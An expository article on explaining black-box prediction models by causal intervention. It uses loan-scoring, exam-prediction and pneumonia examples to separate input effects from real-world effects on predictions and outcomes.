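# Explaining black-box models by causal intervention, with the trained model as the data-generating process

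## Black-box models and the language of causes

Interventional explanation uses experiments to find out why a machine-learning model makes its predictions. An investigator sets the model's inputs to chosen values, records the outputs, and works out which inputs change them. Its vocabulary comes from causal inference, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists developed that vocabulary to study patients, households and markets, where experiments are slow, costly and often unethical. Software is a more unusual subject for it, but is in some ways easier to study.

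### A loan model and its explanations

Suppose a bank has records of past loans. Each record contains what the bank knew when the borrower applied (income, existing debt, late payments in the last two years) and whether the borrower repaid. The bank trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions of repayment fit the records well. The numbers are then fixed, so the trained model is a function f that turns inputs X into a prediction Ŷ, here a score from 0 to 100. The prediction Ŷ is distinct from the real outcome Y, which is repayment or default. An applicant scores 41, the bank lends only to applicants who score at least 50, and she wants to know why she was refused.

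Even the bank may be unable to tell her, because the model may be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. If the bank rents its scores from a vendor, nobody at the bank can inspect the model. If the bank built its own large neural network, its engineers can print every number in the network and still not know what caused the rejection.

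A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such explanations with models that are interpretable by construction, such as a short decision tree, where the path from inputs to decision is already the explanation. According to Rudin, the most common form of post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It yields statements such as "the black box rates people with overdue credit as more likely to default". That statement describes the model, which may be wrong about whether people with overdue credit really do default more often.

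Rudin opposes using imitations to explain black-box models in high-stakes decisions. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. If it agreed perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. She prefers models that are interpretable from the start. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Her argument applies most strongly to imitations of the whole model. A narrower question, such as whether this applicant would have reached 50 with one fewer late payment, can have an exactly correct answer even if nobody can summarise f.

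These narrower questions are causal. Moraffah and colleagues give two examples from credit applications: did a protected feature such as race or gender cause the system to reject this applicant, and would the system have made the same decision if that feature had been different? They argue that methods that use only correlations cannot answer either question.

### Causal models, the do-operator and confounding

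A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable comes by its value. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, define it by four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V, whose values the model determines; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each equation has the form

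V_i ← f_i(PA_i, U_i)

where PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of V_i. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the equation is an assignment, and rearranging it to solve for a cause would make no sense. Drawing a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

A simplified version of the loan case has four variables. J records whether the applicant recently lost a job, I is income (high or low), L is the number of late payments, and Ŷ is the score. Suppose that f receives the applicant's income but ignores it.

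- J ← U_J
- I ← f_I(J, U_I)
- L ← f_L(J, U_L)
- Ŷ ← f(L)

Losing a job (J) lowers income and causes late payments, which lower the score. J is therefore a confounder of income and score, a common cause that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel prizes per head. A third variable, such as prosperity, could produce this correlation.

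The illusion can be large. Suppose that of 200 applicants, 100 lost a job and 100 did not, and that 20 of the first group and 80 of the second have a high income. At either income level, the model passes 30% of the people who lost a job and 90% of those who kept one, because it uses only late payments. Among the 100 high earners, 6 + 72 = 78 pass. Among the 100 low earners, 24 + 18 = 42 pass. The records therefore show a gap of 36 percentage points between high and low earners, although the model never uses income.

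The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator distinguishes setting a value from observing it. P(Ŷ ≥ 50 | I = high) is the pass rate among applicants with high incomes, which is 78%. P(Ŷ ≥ 50 | do(I = high)) is the pass rate after everyone's income is set to high. To compute it, we replace the equation for I with I ← high and leave the other equations unchanged. Job losses and late payments stay as they were, so 60% of all applicants pass. Setting everyone's income to low also gives 60%, so the gap in pass rates between high and low incomes disappears under intervention.

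An investigator who cannot set anything can sometimes get the same answer from records. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a single confounder Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With job loss as Z, this comes to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.6, the correct value. The formula requires that the investigator has recorded job losses and that no other common cause exists. Pearl points out that the data can neither confirm nor refute the second condition in a graph of this kind, so the answer depends on the assumed graph.

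A dispute over COMPAS is similar. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even with age and criminal history included, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. A linear model doesn't fully adjust for nonlinear effects of age and criminal history, so race can help predict what is left over. Moraffah and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence of racial bias in the predictions. Both could be right, because a model that makes no use of race can still produce predictions that differ between racial groups, which may be objectionable in itself.

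### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x), which covers questions such as how much more often high earners pass than low earners. The next is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which covers questions such as what share of applicants would pass if someone set every income to high. The highest is the counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), which asks how a case with a known outcome would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether an applicant who failed with four late payments would have passed with one.

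A question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. In Pearl's example, a shop cannot tell from old sales records what will happen if it doubles a price, because earlier price rises took place under different market conditions. Experiments cannot settle counterfactual questions either, because nobody can rerun a drug trial on the treated patients without the drug. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 restatement of the hierarchy, attributes the barrier between observation and the upper two levels to mathematics, not to data volume or model capacity. Observational data can answer questions at those levels only with additional assumptions about structure.

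Pearl meant the hierarchy as a limit on what learning machines can infer about the world, but it equally limits what people can infer about those machines. A log of past applications and their scores, however long, supports only conclusions about association, such as the 36-point gap above.

### Potential outcomes and the missing half of the data

Statisticians often put the same ideas in another notation. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out a version that he credits to Donald Rubin. Take a unit u, for instance a person, and two possible treatments, t and c (for "control"). The unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), the response under t, and Y_c(u), the response under c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Holland admits as causes only things that could have been otherwise for the same unit, so that schooling can be a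 cause of a student's test result and the student's race or gender cannot. (A field on a form is another matter, since anyone can retype it.)

Nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) on the same unit, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend it on the old one, so the effect of the programme on that child can never be known.

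The statistical way round the problem gives up on the individual and asks for the average causal effect:

T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

In Pearl's notation this is E[Y | do(t)] − E[Y | do(c)]. Suppose the bank wants to know whether automatic payment (t) makes borrowers more punctual than paying by hand (c), and measures punctuality by the number of on-time payments in a year, out of twelve. An all-knowing observer would see this:

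| Borrower | Y_t (automatic) | Y_c (by hand) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla | 11 | 6 | +5 |
| Dan | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Mean | 10.25 | 8.75 | +1.5 |

The average causal effect is (3 + 0 + 5 − 2) / 4 = 1.5 payments, which is also 10.25 − 8.75. The bank sees only one of the two outcomes in each row. If borrowers choose for themselves and only Ana and Ben, who are generally more punctual, sign up for automatic payment, the bank compares their mean of 11 with Carla and Dan's mean of 8 and gets 3, twice the true effect. Recruiting thousands more borrowers would not correct this error if punctual people were still more likely to sign up.

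If the bank draws the two names by lot, there are six possible pairs, and the difference in means is 3, 1.5, 2, 1, 1.5 or 0, depending on the pair. These differences average 1.5, which is the average effect for the four borrowers. A single draw with so few people can be far from that value, but the method does not systematically overestimate or underestimate it, and the error shrinks as the groups grow. Random assignment works because the draw is unrelated to anyone's potential outcomes, so neither group differs systematically from the whole. The calculation also assumes that one borrower's payments do not depend on another's assignment, an assumption that a couple sharing a bank account would violate.

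Experiments can reveal the average effect of automatic payment but not its effect on each individual, so the bank has no way to learn that automatic payment hurts Dan.

Holland's second solution, which he calls the scientific solution, does apply to individual cases. Someone who flicks a light switch off and on believes that they have seen both potential outcomes for the same room. This assumes that the result does not depend on when they try and that the first flick does not alter the response to the second. They would be much less confident if the light had been flickering by itself. Such assumptions are usually untenable for a person or an economy. A trained model is more like the light switch, and the case for explaining it by intervention starts from the claim that the fundamental problem does not arise for it.

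The two notations are compatible. Ganguly and colleagues explain that a person's potential outcome under t is the value Y takes in a structural causal model after do(T = t), with the background variables U at that person's values.

### What makes an answer an explanation

An influential view for much of the twentieth century was that explanations need not be causal. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to derive it from a law of nature and particular circumstances. A flagpole's shadow poses a problem for this view. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ. With a 10-metre pole and the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 metres long, and the derivation seems to explain it. But the same law also lets us derive the pole's height from the shadow, as h = s · tan θ, and the shadow's length does not explain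 why the pole is 10 metres high. Wesley Salmon's diagnosis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, was that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

This only helps if we can say what it means for one thing to cause another. Woodward, in *Explanation*, defines causation in terms of manipulation. Putting up a longer pole while leaving everything else alone lengthens the shadow, but changing the shadow by moving the light source doesn't change the pole. On his account, an explanation conveys how the outcome would have differed if the explaining factor had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the usual label for this, "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and the criterion behind it, which is that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change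 E or its probability distribution. An intervention here is an unconfounded manipulation of C, which affects E, if at all, only through C.

Association does poorly by this standard. It is symmetric, like the flagpole equation, and very different causal structures can produce the same pattern of association. For example, air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm. Salmon had hoped to recover this structure from statistics alone, because once we know the pressure, the barometer adds no information about the storm. Woodward objects that the pattern would be the same if the barometer controlled the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. We could distinguish these two structures by forcing the barometer needle to another position and watching the weather.

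Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply Woodward's account to machine learning, where the thing to explain is the prediction Ŷ. They object that standard measures of "feature importance" rank inputs largely by association, for instance by the size of a regression coefficient. An input can therefore rank high only because it is correlated with an omitted variable that the model actually depends on. Income in the loan example would rank high for this reason. An applicant who treated the ranking as an explanation might find better-paid work to raise her score, but the score would stay at 41 if her late payments did not change.

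Woodward's account also allows an explanation to hold over only a limited range. Hooke's law correctly describes how a spring's force changes as one stretches it, until the spring breaks. Similarly, a finding that each late payment lowers an applicant's score by eight points might hold for up to five late payments and fail at twenty, but it would still explain the scores of applicants with five or fewer.

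The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection that matters particularly for large models. Critics argue that if explanations are better the more what-if questions they answer, the most detailed one is always the best. For a neural network, that would be the complete list of its internal numbers, which answers every question about the score but is of no use to the applicant. The criterion separates factors that make a difference from factors that do not, but someone must still choose the level of description at which to look for them, such as single pixels and internal numbers or things that people have names for.

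## The trained model as a data-generating process

Suppose the applicant who scored 41 has four late payments on her form. An analyst at the bank changes the 4 to a 3, leaves every other field alone and runs the model again. The new score is 49, so one fewer late payment would have raised her score by eight points but left her one point short of a loan. In Holland's notation, the unit u is her application, and the analyst has seen both of its potential outcomes, Ŷ_4(u) = 41 and Ŷ_3(u) = 49, without needing a control group or a theory of why people pay late.

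### The argument and what breaks it

A data-generating process is the mechanism that produces the values of a variable. For repayment, that mechanism is a borrower's life, which nobody can rerun. For the score Ŷ, it is the trained model together with whatever supplies its inputs, and the bank can operate the model at will. The case for explaining the model by experiment rests on four premises:

1. The trained model f produces Ŷ from its inputs and from nothing else.
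2. The investigator can set every input.
3. Setting the inputs leaves f unchanged.
4. The investigator can run f again on the same case.

If all of this is true, two runs that differ in one input can differ in output only because of that input. An investigator can run such a pair for any case, and so can measure the input's effect on Ŷ instead of inferring it. The result also avoids the weakness Rudin found in imitations of a black box. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Machine Learning* that a statement such as "you would have received the loan with a higher income" is always true of the model if it comes from the model's actual predictions, whereas an approximation of the model can be wrong.

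By contrast, Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, explain a model by treating its inputs and outputs as observational data, like medical records. They estimate the average effect of each input with statistical methods that require several assumptions, including that the investigator has recorded all confounders and that every treatment has some chance of occurring in every kind of case (positivity). They also accept Holland's fundamental problem, that only one potential outcome can be observed for each unit. But their method presupposes that someone can probe the model with any input, and anyone who can do that can also observe the other potential outcome.

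Each premise can fail in practice, and the consequences differ.

The claim that nothing else produces Ŷ is true of f by definition, because a neural network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, but hidden inputs may make it false of the product built around f. A company that offers a language model may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) or today's date to each query. If a hidden input has the same value in both runs, the measured effect is correct for that value, though it might differ under another. If the hidden input varies independently of the investigator's choices, it adds noise, which shrinks with averaging. A hidden input can mislead the investigator about f when it changes along with the input under study. Suppose a scoring service uses the applicant's name and postcode to fetch a credit file. An analyst who changes the postcode may cause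 the service to fetch a different file, or none. The resulting change in score is an effect of the postcode on the whole service, but it may not be an effect of the postcode on f.

A model's owner usually has complete control over its inputs, but outsiders usually don't. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define black-box access as complete control of the inputs and full observability of the outputs, which they describe as typical of software testing. They contrast this with studies of targeted advertising, where researchers working through a public website control only some inputs, see only some outputs and know little about what the inputs usually look like. Investigators without full control need assumptions again. Kaddour and colleagues describe a method that relies on a causal graph when nobody can evaluate the model at arbitrary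 inputs.

The third premise, that f stays the same, fails when a vendor updates the model without telling anyone. Kaddour and colleagues observe that most explanation methods assume a static black box although real models get updated, and that little work addresses the problem. Suppose the analyst submits a batch of forms with three late payments in the morning and the same forms with four in the afternoon, and at noon the vendor switches to a version that scores everyone five points lower. The fourth late payment then appears to lower the score by 13 points instead of eight, because the time of day is a confounder. The analyst can reduce this bias by submitting the forms in random order, as drug trials assign treatments at random, so that the update affects both sets of forms about equally. The analyst can also run the same queries at the beginning and end of the study. If the answers differ,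 something has changed, but matching answers don't rule out a change elsewhere in f.

Memory and random sampling complicate rerunning the model on the same case. Unlike Holland's light switch, a chat assistant that keeps the conversation receives the first question and its answer as part of the input to the second question. Starting a new session for every query removes this carryover unless the provider also stores notes between sessions.

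Sampling is harder to avoid. A language model usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so identical prompts can produce different answers. The investigator then has to compare the distributions of answers with and without an edit. Suppose a language model approves an application in 60% of runs, and in 70% after an edit. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each, it is about 2.1 points, and chance is an implausible explanation. With enough runs, the investigator can measure average effects to any desired precision. But the investigator cannot observe whether one particular answer would have been different, as is also true for patients, unless the random seed can be held fixed.

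### From correlated inputs to a node for the prediction

Datta and colleagues came to the idea because the inputs of real models correlate with one another. They imagine a classifier that helps a moving company to hire. Its inputs include each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, and men can on average lift more. Hiring will correlate with gender whichever of the two inputs the classifier uses, but which one it uses may decide a discrimination case, since US law allows a defence of business necessity for lifting ability. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces the gender on every woman's form with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%, so the classifier was using lifting ability.

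Their general measure of the influence of input i is

ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X_{−i}U_i)

where Q is any quantity of interest, such as the share of women approved, X stands for the real cases, and X_{−i}U_i stands for the same cases with input i replaced by a random draw U_i from its usual distribution. Because the draw ignores everything else about the case, it breaks the correlation between input i and the other inputs.

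To compare this measure with observational ones, Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to predict income from US census data and arrests from a survey of young Americans. They trained each classifier once with gender among its inputs and once without. The observational measures barely changed. For logistic regression on the census data, removing gender changed the correlation between gender and the prediction from 0.218 to 0.215, and a measure of the disparity between men and women from 0.286 to 0.295. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0, as it must for any model without a gender input. In a harder test, they introduced discrimination of a known size by assigning people to ZIP codes at random and rejecting every member of the protected group in some fraction of the codes. The measured influence of gender rose almost linearly with that fraction.

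In *Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction*, Blöbaum and Shimizu (2017) describe a prediction model as "a new data generation process" whose output Ŷ differs from the target Y. They represent this process by adding a node for Ŷ to the causal graph of the world, which already contains Y, and drawing an arrow to Ŷ from every predictor. If the model is linear, its coefficients are the strengths of these arrows. The arrows around Ŷ can differ from those around Y. For example, an infection causes a fever, but in a model that diagnoses infections from temperature, the recorded temperature causes the diagnosis.

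In machine learning, "data generation" can also mean using one model's output to train another model or its own successor. The synthetic text or labels replace real ones, and they are useful if the new model learns well from them. Interventional explanation uses a model's outputs only as a record of how that model behaves. An imitation model of the kind Rudin criticises is a borderline case, because it learns from f's outputs but its purpose is to describe f.

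Blöbaum and Shimizu wanted to know which real change would lead a classifier to label a patient healthy, so their interventions alter the patient. Suppose a health score rises by 2 for each unit of a medicine and falls by 1 for each unit of blood pressure, and each unit of the medicine raises the patient's blood pressure by 3. Increasing only the recorded dose by one unit raises the score by 2. Giving the patient one more unit also raises their blood pressure, so the score changes by 2 − 3 = −1. Only the second calculation requires knowing how the medicine affects blood pressure.

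*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates these two operations by giving each feature two nodes. One is the true feature of the object, X̃_j, such as the number of late payments a borrower has made. The other is the value given to the algorithm, X_j, such as the number in the late-payments field. In ordinary use an arrow runs from X̃_j to X_j, and the two are equal. An input intervention cuts this arrow and sets X_j directly, for example by entering 3 in the field for a borrower who has made four late payments. A world intervention changes X̃_j itself, which may change other features too.

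No arrow runs from one input field to another, so setting one leaves the others unchanged, however the true features are related. Janzing and colleagues conclude that an investigator can be agnostic about those relations and needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, which they admit seems trivial. They also acknowledge that the paper by Datta and colleagues already contained their ideas, at least implicitly.

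Recent work extends the view of the trained model as a data-generating process in different directions. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) treats a trained network's outputs as results in a data-generating system and includes training in the causal graph, where the true labels influence the training data, the data shape the weights, and the weights produce the prediction Ŷ. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) combines the black box and a causal model of human concepts into a single causal model, in which the black box is one mechanism. *OCCAM* (2026) explains image classifiers when an investigator can only submit images and read the scores, so every explanation has to come from controlled changes to the images.

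### The query procedure

To find the average effect of setting some inputs, an investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the inputs to set, T, and their values, x_T.
2. Draw a real case from the records and keep its values for all the other inputs.
3. Overwrite the inputs in T with x_T, query the model and record the output.
4. Repeat with many cases and average the outputs.

The average estimates the quantity that Janzing and colleagues derive:

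E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

The left side is a causal quantity. The right side contains only the function f, which the investigator can query, and a distribution for the remaining inputs, which the investigator can sample. Because each draw takes all the remaining values from a single case, the correlations among them survive. Only their correlation with the inputs in T disappears. The difference between two such averages, for two values of x_T, is an average causal effect on Ŷ. For the effect on one applicant, the investigator skips the drawing and averaging and keeps her own values for the rest. (Drawing the rest from their usual distribution is itself a choice, and a disputed one.)

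For the 200 loan applications in the earlier example, the analyst sets every income field to "high" and runs the model, then does the same with "low". Both runs give a 60% pass rate, the same as Pearl's adjustment formula gave. Unlike the formula, this method doesn't require the record of job losses or the assumption about other confounders.

Datta and colleagues also give a bound on the number of draws. For an outcome between 0 and 1, an average over n draws lies within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

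n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a pass rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws, regardless of how many records the bank has. In their experiments, they used 37,000 samples for each measure. Computing the average influence of the inputs took about a second for three of the four kinds of classifier and more than five minutes for the fourth, a support vector machine. Making this many queries is easy for a bank that runs its own small model, but may be expensive for a customer who pays a vendor for each one.

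Setting one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that act together. Datta and colleagues consider a classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age or income alone has no effect, but changing both leads to approval. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated in the census data, no single input had any influence on the classification. The investigator therefore has to set inputs in groups, but a model with 20 inputs has over a million possible groups. Datta and colleagues sample from these and combine the results with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

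Because so many experiments are possible, it helps to choose each one based on the results of the last. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) tested this by having the language model GPT-4o reverse-engineer three types of black box. GPT-4o did better when it could run its own interventions than when it only received observations. When it received data from such interventions without having chosen them, it did worse on all three types than when it intervened itself. So, at least for this model, part of the benefit came from using each query to test and refine a current hypothesis.

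### Two inputs that always agree

Janzing and colleagues use a tiny function to show what observation can miss. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, where both inputs are 0 or 1, and suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every recorded case, half of the time both 0 and half of the time both 1. An investigator who sees only the log knows that the output is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1). Four functions with outputs of 0 or 1 fit this log perfectly:

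| Input (x1, x2) | In the log? | x1 | x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 or x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A million more rows would not rule out any of the four candidates, since each row would repeat one of the first two lines. Two queries, (1,0) and (0,1), are enough to identify the function. If they return 1 and 0 respectively, the function is x1.

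In the log, E[Ŷ | x2 = 1] = 1 and E[Ŷ | x2 = 0] = 0, so x2 predicts the output perfectly. But under intervention, E[Ŷ | do(x2 = 1)] = E[f(X1, 1)] = 1/2, and do(x2 = 0) also gives 1/2, so the effect of x2 is zero. For x1, the two interventional averages are 1 and 0, so the effect is 1.

Khademi and Honavar conjecture that a large enough sample of inputs and outputs reveals all the causal information in a model. In the example, a sample from ordinary use is not enough, however large it is. No recorded case combines x1 = 1 with x2 = 0, so their positivity assumption fails and an investigator has to create that case. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) makes the same point with age and income, where holding age fixed and varying income distinguishes three classifiers. On this account, causal testing requires atypical cases that break the correlations between features.

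A model's response to an atypical case may be arbitrary. If x1 and x2 were also equal throughout the training data, training did not constrain the output at (1,0), though that output is still a fact about f. And if the two inputs remain equal for every future applicant, all four functions will always make the same decisions. The distinction between them would then matter only to someone who cares what the model uses, such as a court that must decide whether it uses gender or lifting ability.

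### Is this only the study of a function?

If anyone can set the model's inputs, causal language may seem like an elaborate way to describe trying out a function. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) come close to saying so in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. They agree that any function from inputs to outputs counts as a simple deterministic causal model, with an arrow to each output from every input that can affect it, but they hold that this adds nothing formally new to the theory of causal models. In their view, causal models are valuable because they predict the results of interventions that nobody can carry out, whereas here the investigator can observe every variable and carry out every intervention. They add that freely choosing an input does count as an intervention, since the chosen value may never occur in the data, but that it relies on no specific causal knowledge.

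Tull and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and their point supports the argument from the four premises. Experiments on models are easy because the hard part of causal inference is missing. The causal vocabulary is still useful, and they acknowledge that it clarifies matters. It helps us explain why a log of a million cases can be less informative than two queries. It also helps us identify what can go wrong in an experiment on a commercial service, such as an unannounced update, whereas someone who thinks of the service only as a function has no reason to randomise the order of the queries.

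They also mention that an input rarely has exactly no influence on an output in a deep network, because almost every input connects to every output. An arrow showing that an input has some effect is therefore hardly informative, and the investigator has to ask how large the effect is.

Knowing a model's output for every input may not explain how the model computes it. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, so anyone can predict its output for all 1,000 combinations. But infinitely many algorithms produce the same sums, so the researchers had to intervene on the network's internal states to find out whether it adds the first two numbers before the third. Experiments on inputs can establish which inputs matter and by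 how much, but not the model's intermediate steps.

### Are the effects really associations?

The opposite objection is that people expect too much of such experiments. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, represents a model as a function from X to Y and warns that the distribution P(Y | X), estimated from observational data, reflects associations that may not be causal. A hidden variable might affect both X and Y, Y might cause X, or the two might form a feedback loop. The paper concludes that nobody can compute P(Y | do(X = x)) without the causal graph.

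The warning is sound for anyone who has only a log, and for the real outcome Y, but it does not apply to the prediction Ŷ when the analyst can query the model. There is no confounding, because a confounder would have to influence the input value, which the analyst alone sets. The score cannot cause the input, because the model computes the score only after the analyst enters the input. Feedback does occur over time, for instance when a refused applicant falls further behind on her bills and scores even lower the next year, but it cannot occur within a single run. The relevant part of the graph, an arrow from each input to Ŷ, is known from how the system works.

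Even if a model learned everything it does from associations, its inputs still cause its outputs, because how a mechanism came about is a separate question from how it operates. Suppose a loan officer reads old files, notices that borrowers from one district defaulted more often, and from then on refuses everyone who lives there. The pattern in the files may have been a coincidence, or the result of a factory closure long ago. An applicant from that district would still get the loan if she wrote a different address on the form, so her address causes the refusal even if it has never caused a default.

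## Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

An applicant's address can affect her score without affecting whether she repays. Even the effect on the score is ambiguous, because typing a new address into the form is different from moving house. Anyone who uses a causal explanation of a model therefore needs to keep three effects apart:

- The **input effect** is the change in the prediction Ŷ when someone changes one value in the model's input and leaves the rest of the input alone.
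- The **world effect on the prediction** is the change in Ŷ when someone changes the real feature, its consequences reach the other features, and the model receives all the new values.
- The **world effect on the outcome** is the change in the real outcome Y after the same real change.

### One example, three effects

Suppose a school predicts its pupils' final exam marks. X1 is the number of hours of private tuition a pupil has had, X2 is the pupil's mark in a mock exam, and Y is the final mark. U is talent, which the school doesn't record and which is unrelated to tuition. An hour of tuition adds one mark to the mock and two to the final, because half of the benefit comes after the mock:

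X2 = X1 + U

Y = 2·X1 + U

The school trains a model on past pupils. Talent isn't in the data, but the other two variables reveal it, since U = X2 − X1. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives 2·X1 + X2 − X1, so the best predictor is

Ŷ = X1 + X2

A pupil with 5 hours of tuition and a talent of 50 gets 55 in the mock and 60 in the final, and the model correctly predicts 60. Here is what happens after four different changes:

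| Change | X1 | X2 | Ŷ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| An analyst types 6 in the tuition field | 6 | 55 | 61 | 60 |
| The pupil takes a sixth hour of tuition | 6 | 56 | 62 | 62 |
| An analyst types 56 in the mock field | 5 | 56 | 61 | 60 |
| A generous examiner adds a mark to the mock | 5 | 56 | 61 | 60 |

The effects per unit are therefore:

| Feature | Input effect | World effect on the prediction | World effect on the outcome |
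|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition (X1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mock mark (X2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An hour of tuition adds two marks to the final, and an extra mark in the mock adds none. A head teacher who saw only the input effects would think that the hour and the mock mark were worth the same.

The model in effect estimates talent from the gap between the mock mark and the hours of tuition. An hour of real tuition raises both by one, so the gap still equals the pupil's talent and the prediction stays correct. The examiner's generosity widens the gap, so the model overestimates the pupil.

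Measuring each of the three effects also requires different knowledge. Anyone who can query f can measure the input effect. The world effect on the prediction also depends on how the feature affects the other features (here, tuition raises mock marks). The world effect on the outcome depends on how final marks come about, not on f.

Blöbaum and Shimizu tested what happens when input effects are used to plan real changes. They generated 1,000 random linear causal systems with 70 variables each, trained a classifier in each system, and looked for an intervention on one variable that would move new cases into a chosen class. When they calculated the intervention from the classifier's coefficients alone, only about 68% of the new cases ended up in that class, however confident a classification they aimed for. When they also included the intervention's effects on other features, they could bring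 the share as close to 100% as they liked. They then tried both calculations on fuel-economy data for about 400 cars. The calculation that included effects on other features recommended eight cylinders for 15 miles per gallon, six for 21 and four for 30. The calculation from coefficients alone recommended negative or unrealistically large numbers of cylinders.

They add that the world effects on Ŷ and on Y differ unless the model's inputs are exactly the direct causes of Y. That is too strong as a general rule, since the two effects agree for tuition even though one input, the mock mark, is not a cause of the final mark. The choice of inputs still matters. If the school left out the mock mark, the best predictor would be 2·X1 plus the average talent, and all three effects of tuition would be 2. The model would be easier to interpret causally, but less accurate.

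### When an experiment on the model describes the world

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Entering "asthma" in the model's input therefore lowers the predicted risk, but a doctor who concluded that asthma is protective and sent patients with asthma home could cause deaths.

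Zhao and Hastie ask when it is safe to draw a conclusion about the world from a model. They start from the partial dependence plot, a popular tool that the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. For a feature X_S, with X_C standing for all the other features, it shows

g_S(x_S) = E[g(x_S, X_C)]

where g is the trained model (f in the notation used so far). This is the average that the query procedure estimates, so the plot shows average input effects. Pearl's backdoor adjustment, a general version of his formula for a single confounder, is

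E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C)

If the model accurately predicts the average outcome for each combination of features, then g(x_S, x_C) equals the expectation under the integral, and the two formulas are identical. The plot then shows the world effect on the outcome, provided that the other features satisfy Pearl's backdoor criterion:

1. None of the other features is a descendant of X_S, meaning a direct or indirect effect of it.
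2. The other features block every back-door path between X_S and Y. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that begins with an arrow into X_S.

Adjusting for a recorded common cause blocks the path that runs through it. A collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path by itself, and adjusting for it opens the path.

If no other feature is a descendant of X_S, a real change in X_S does not change the other features, so the input effect equals the world effect on the prediction. In the table of exam effects, these two effects are equal for the mock mark (1 and 1) but not for tuition (1 and 2), because tuition raises the mock mark. If the other features block every back-door path and the model is accurate, the world effect on the prediction equals the world effect on the outcome. These are equal for tuition (2 and 2), which has no back-door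 paths, but not for the mock mark (1 and 0), because the path from the mock through talent to the final remains open.

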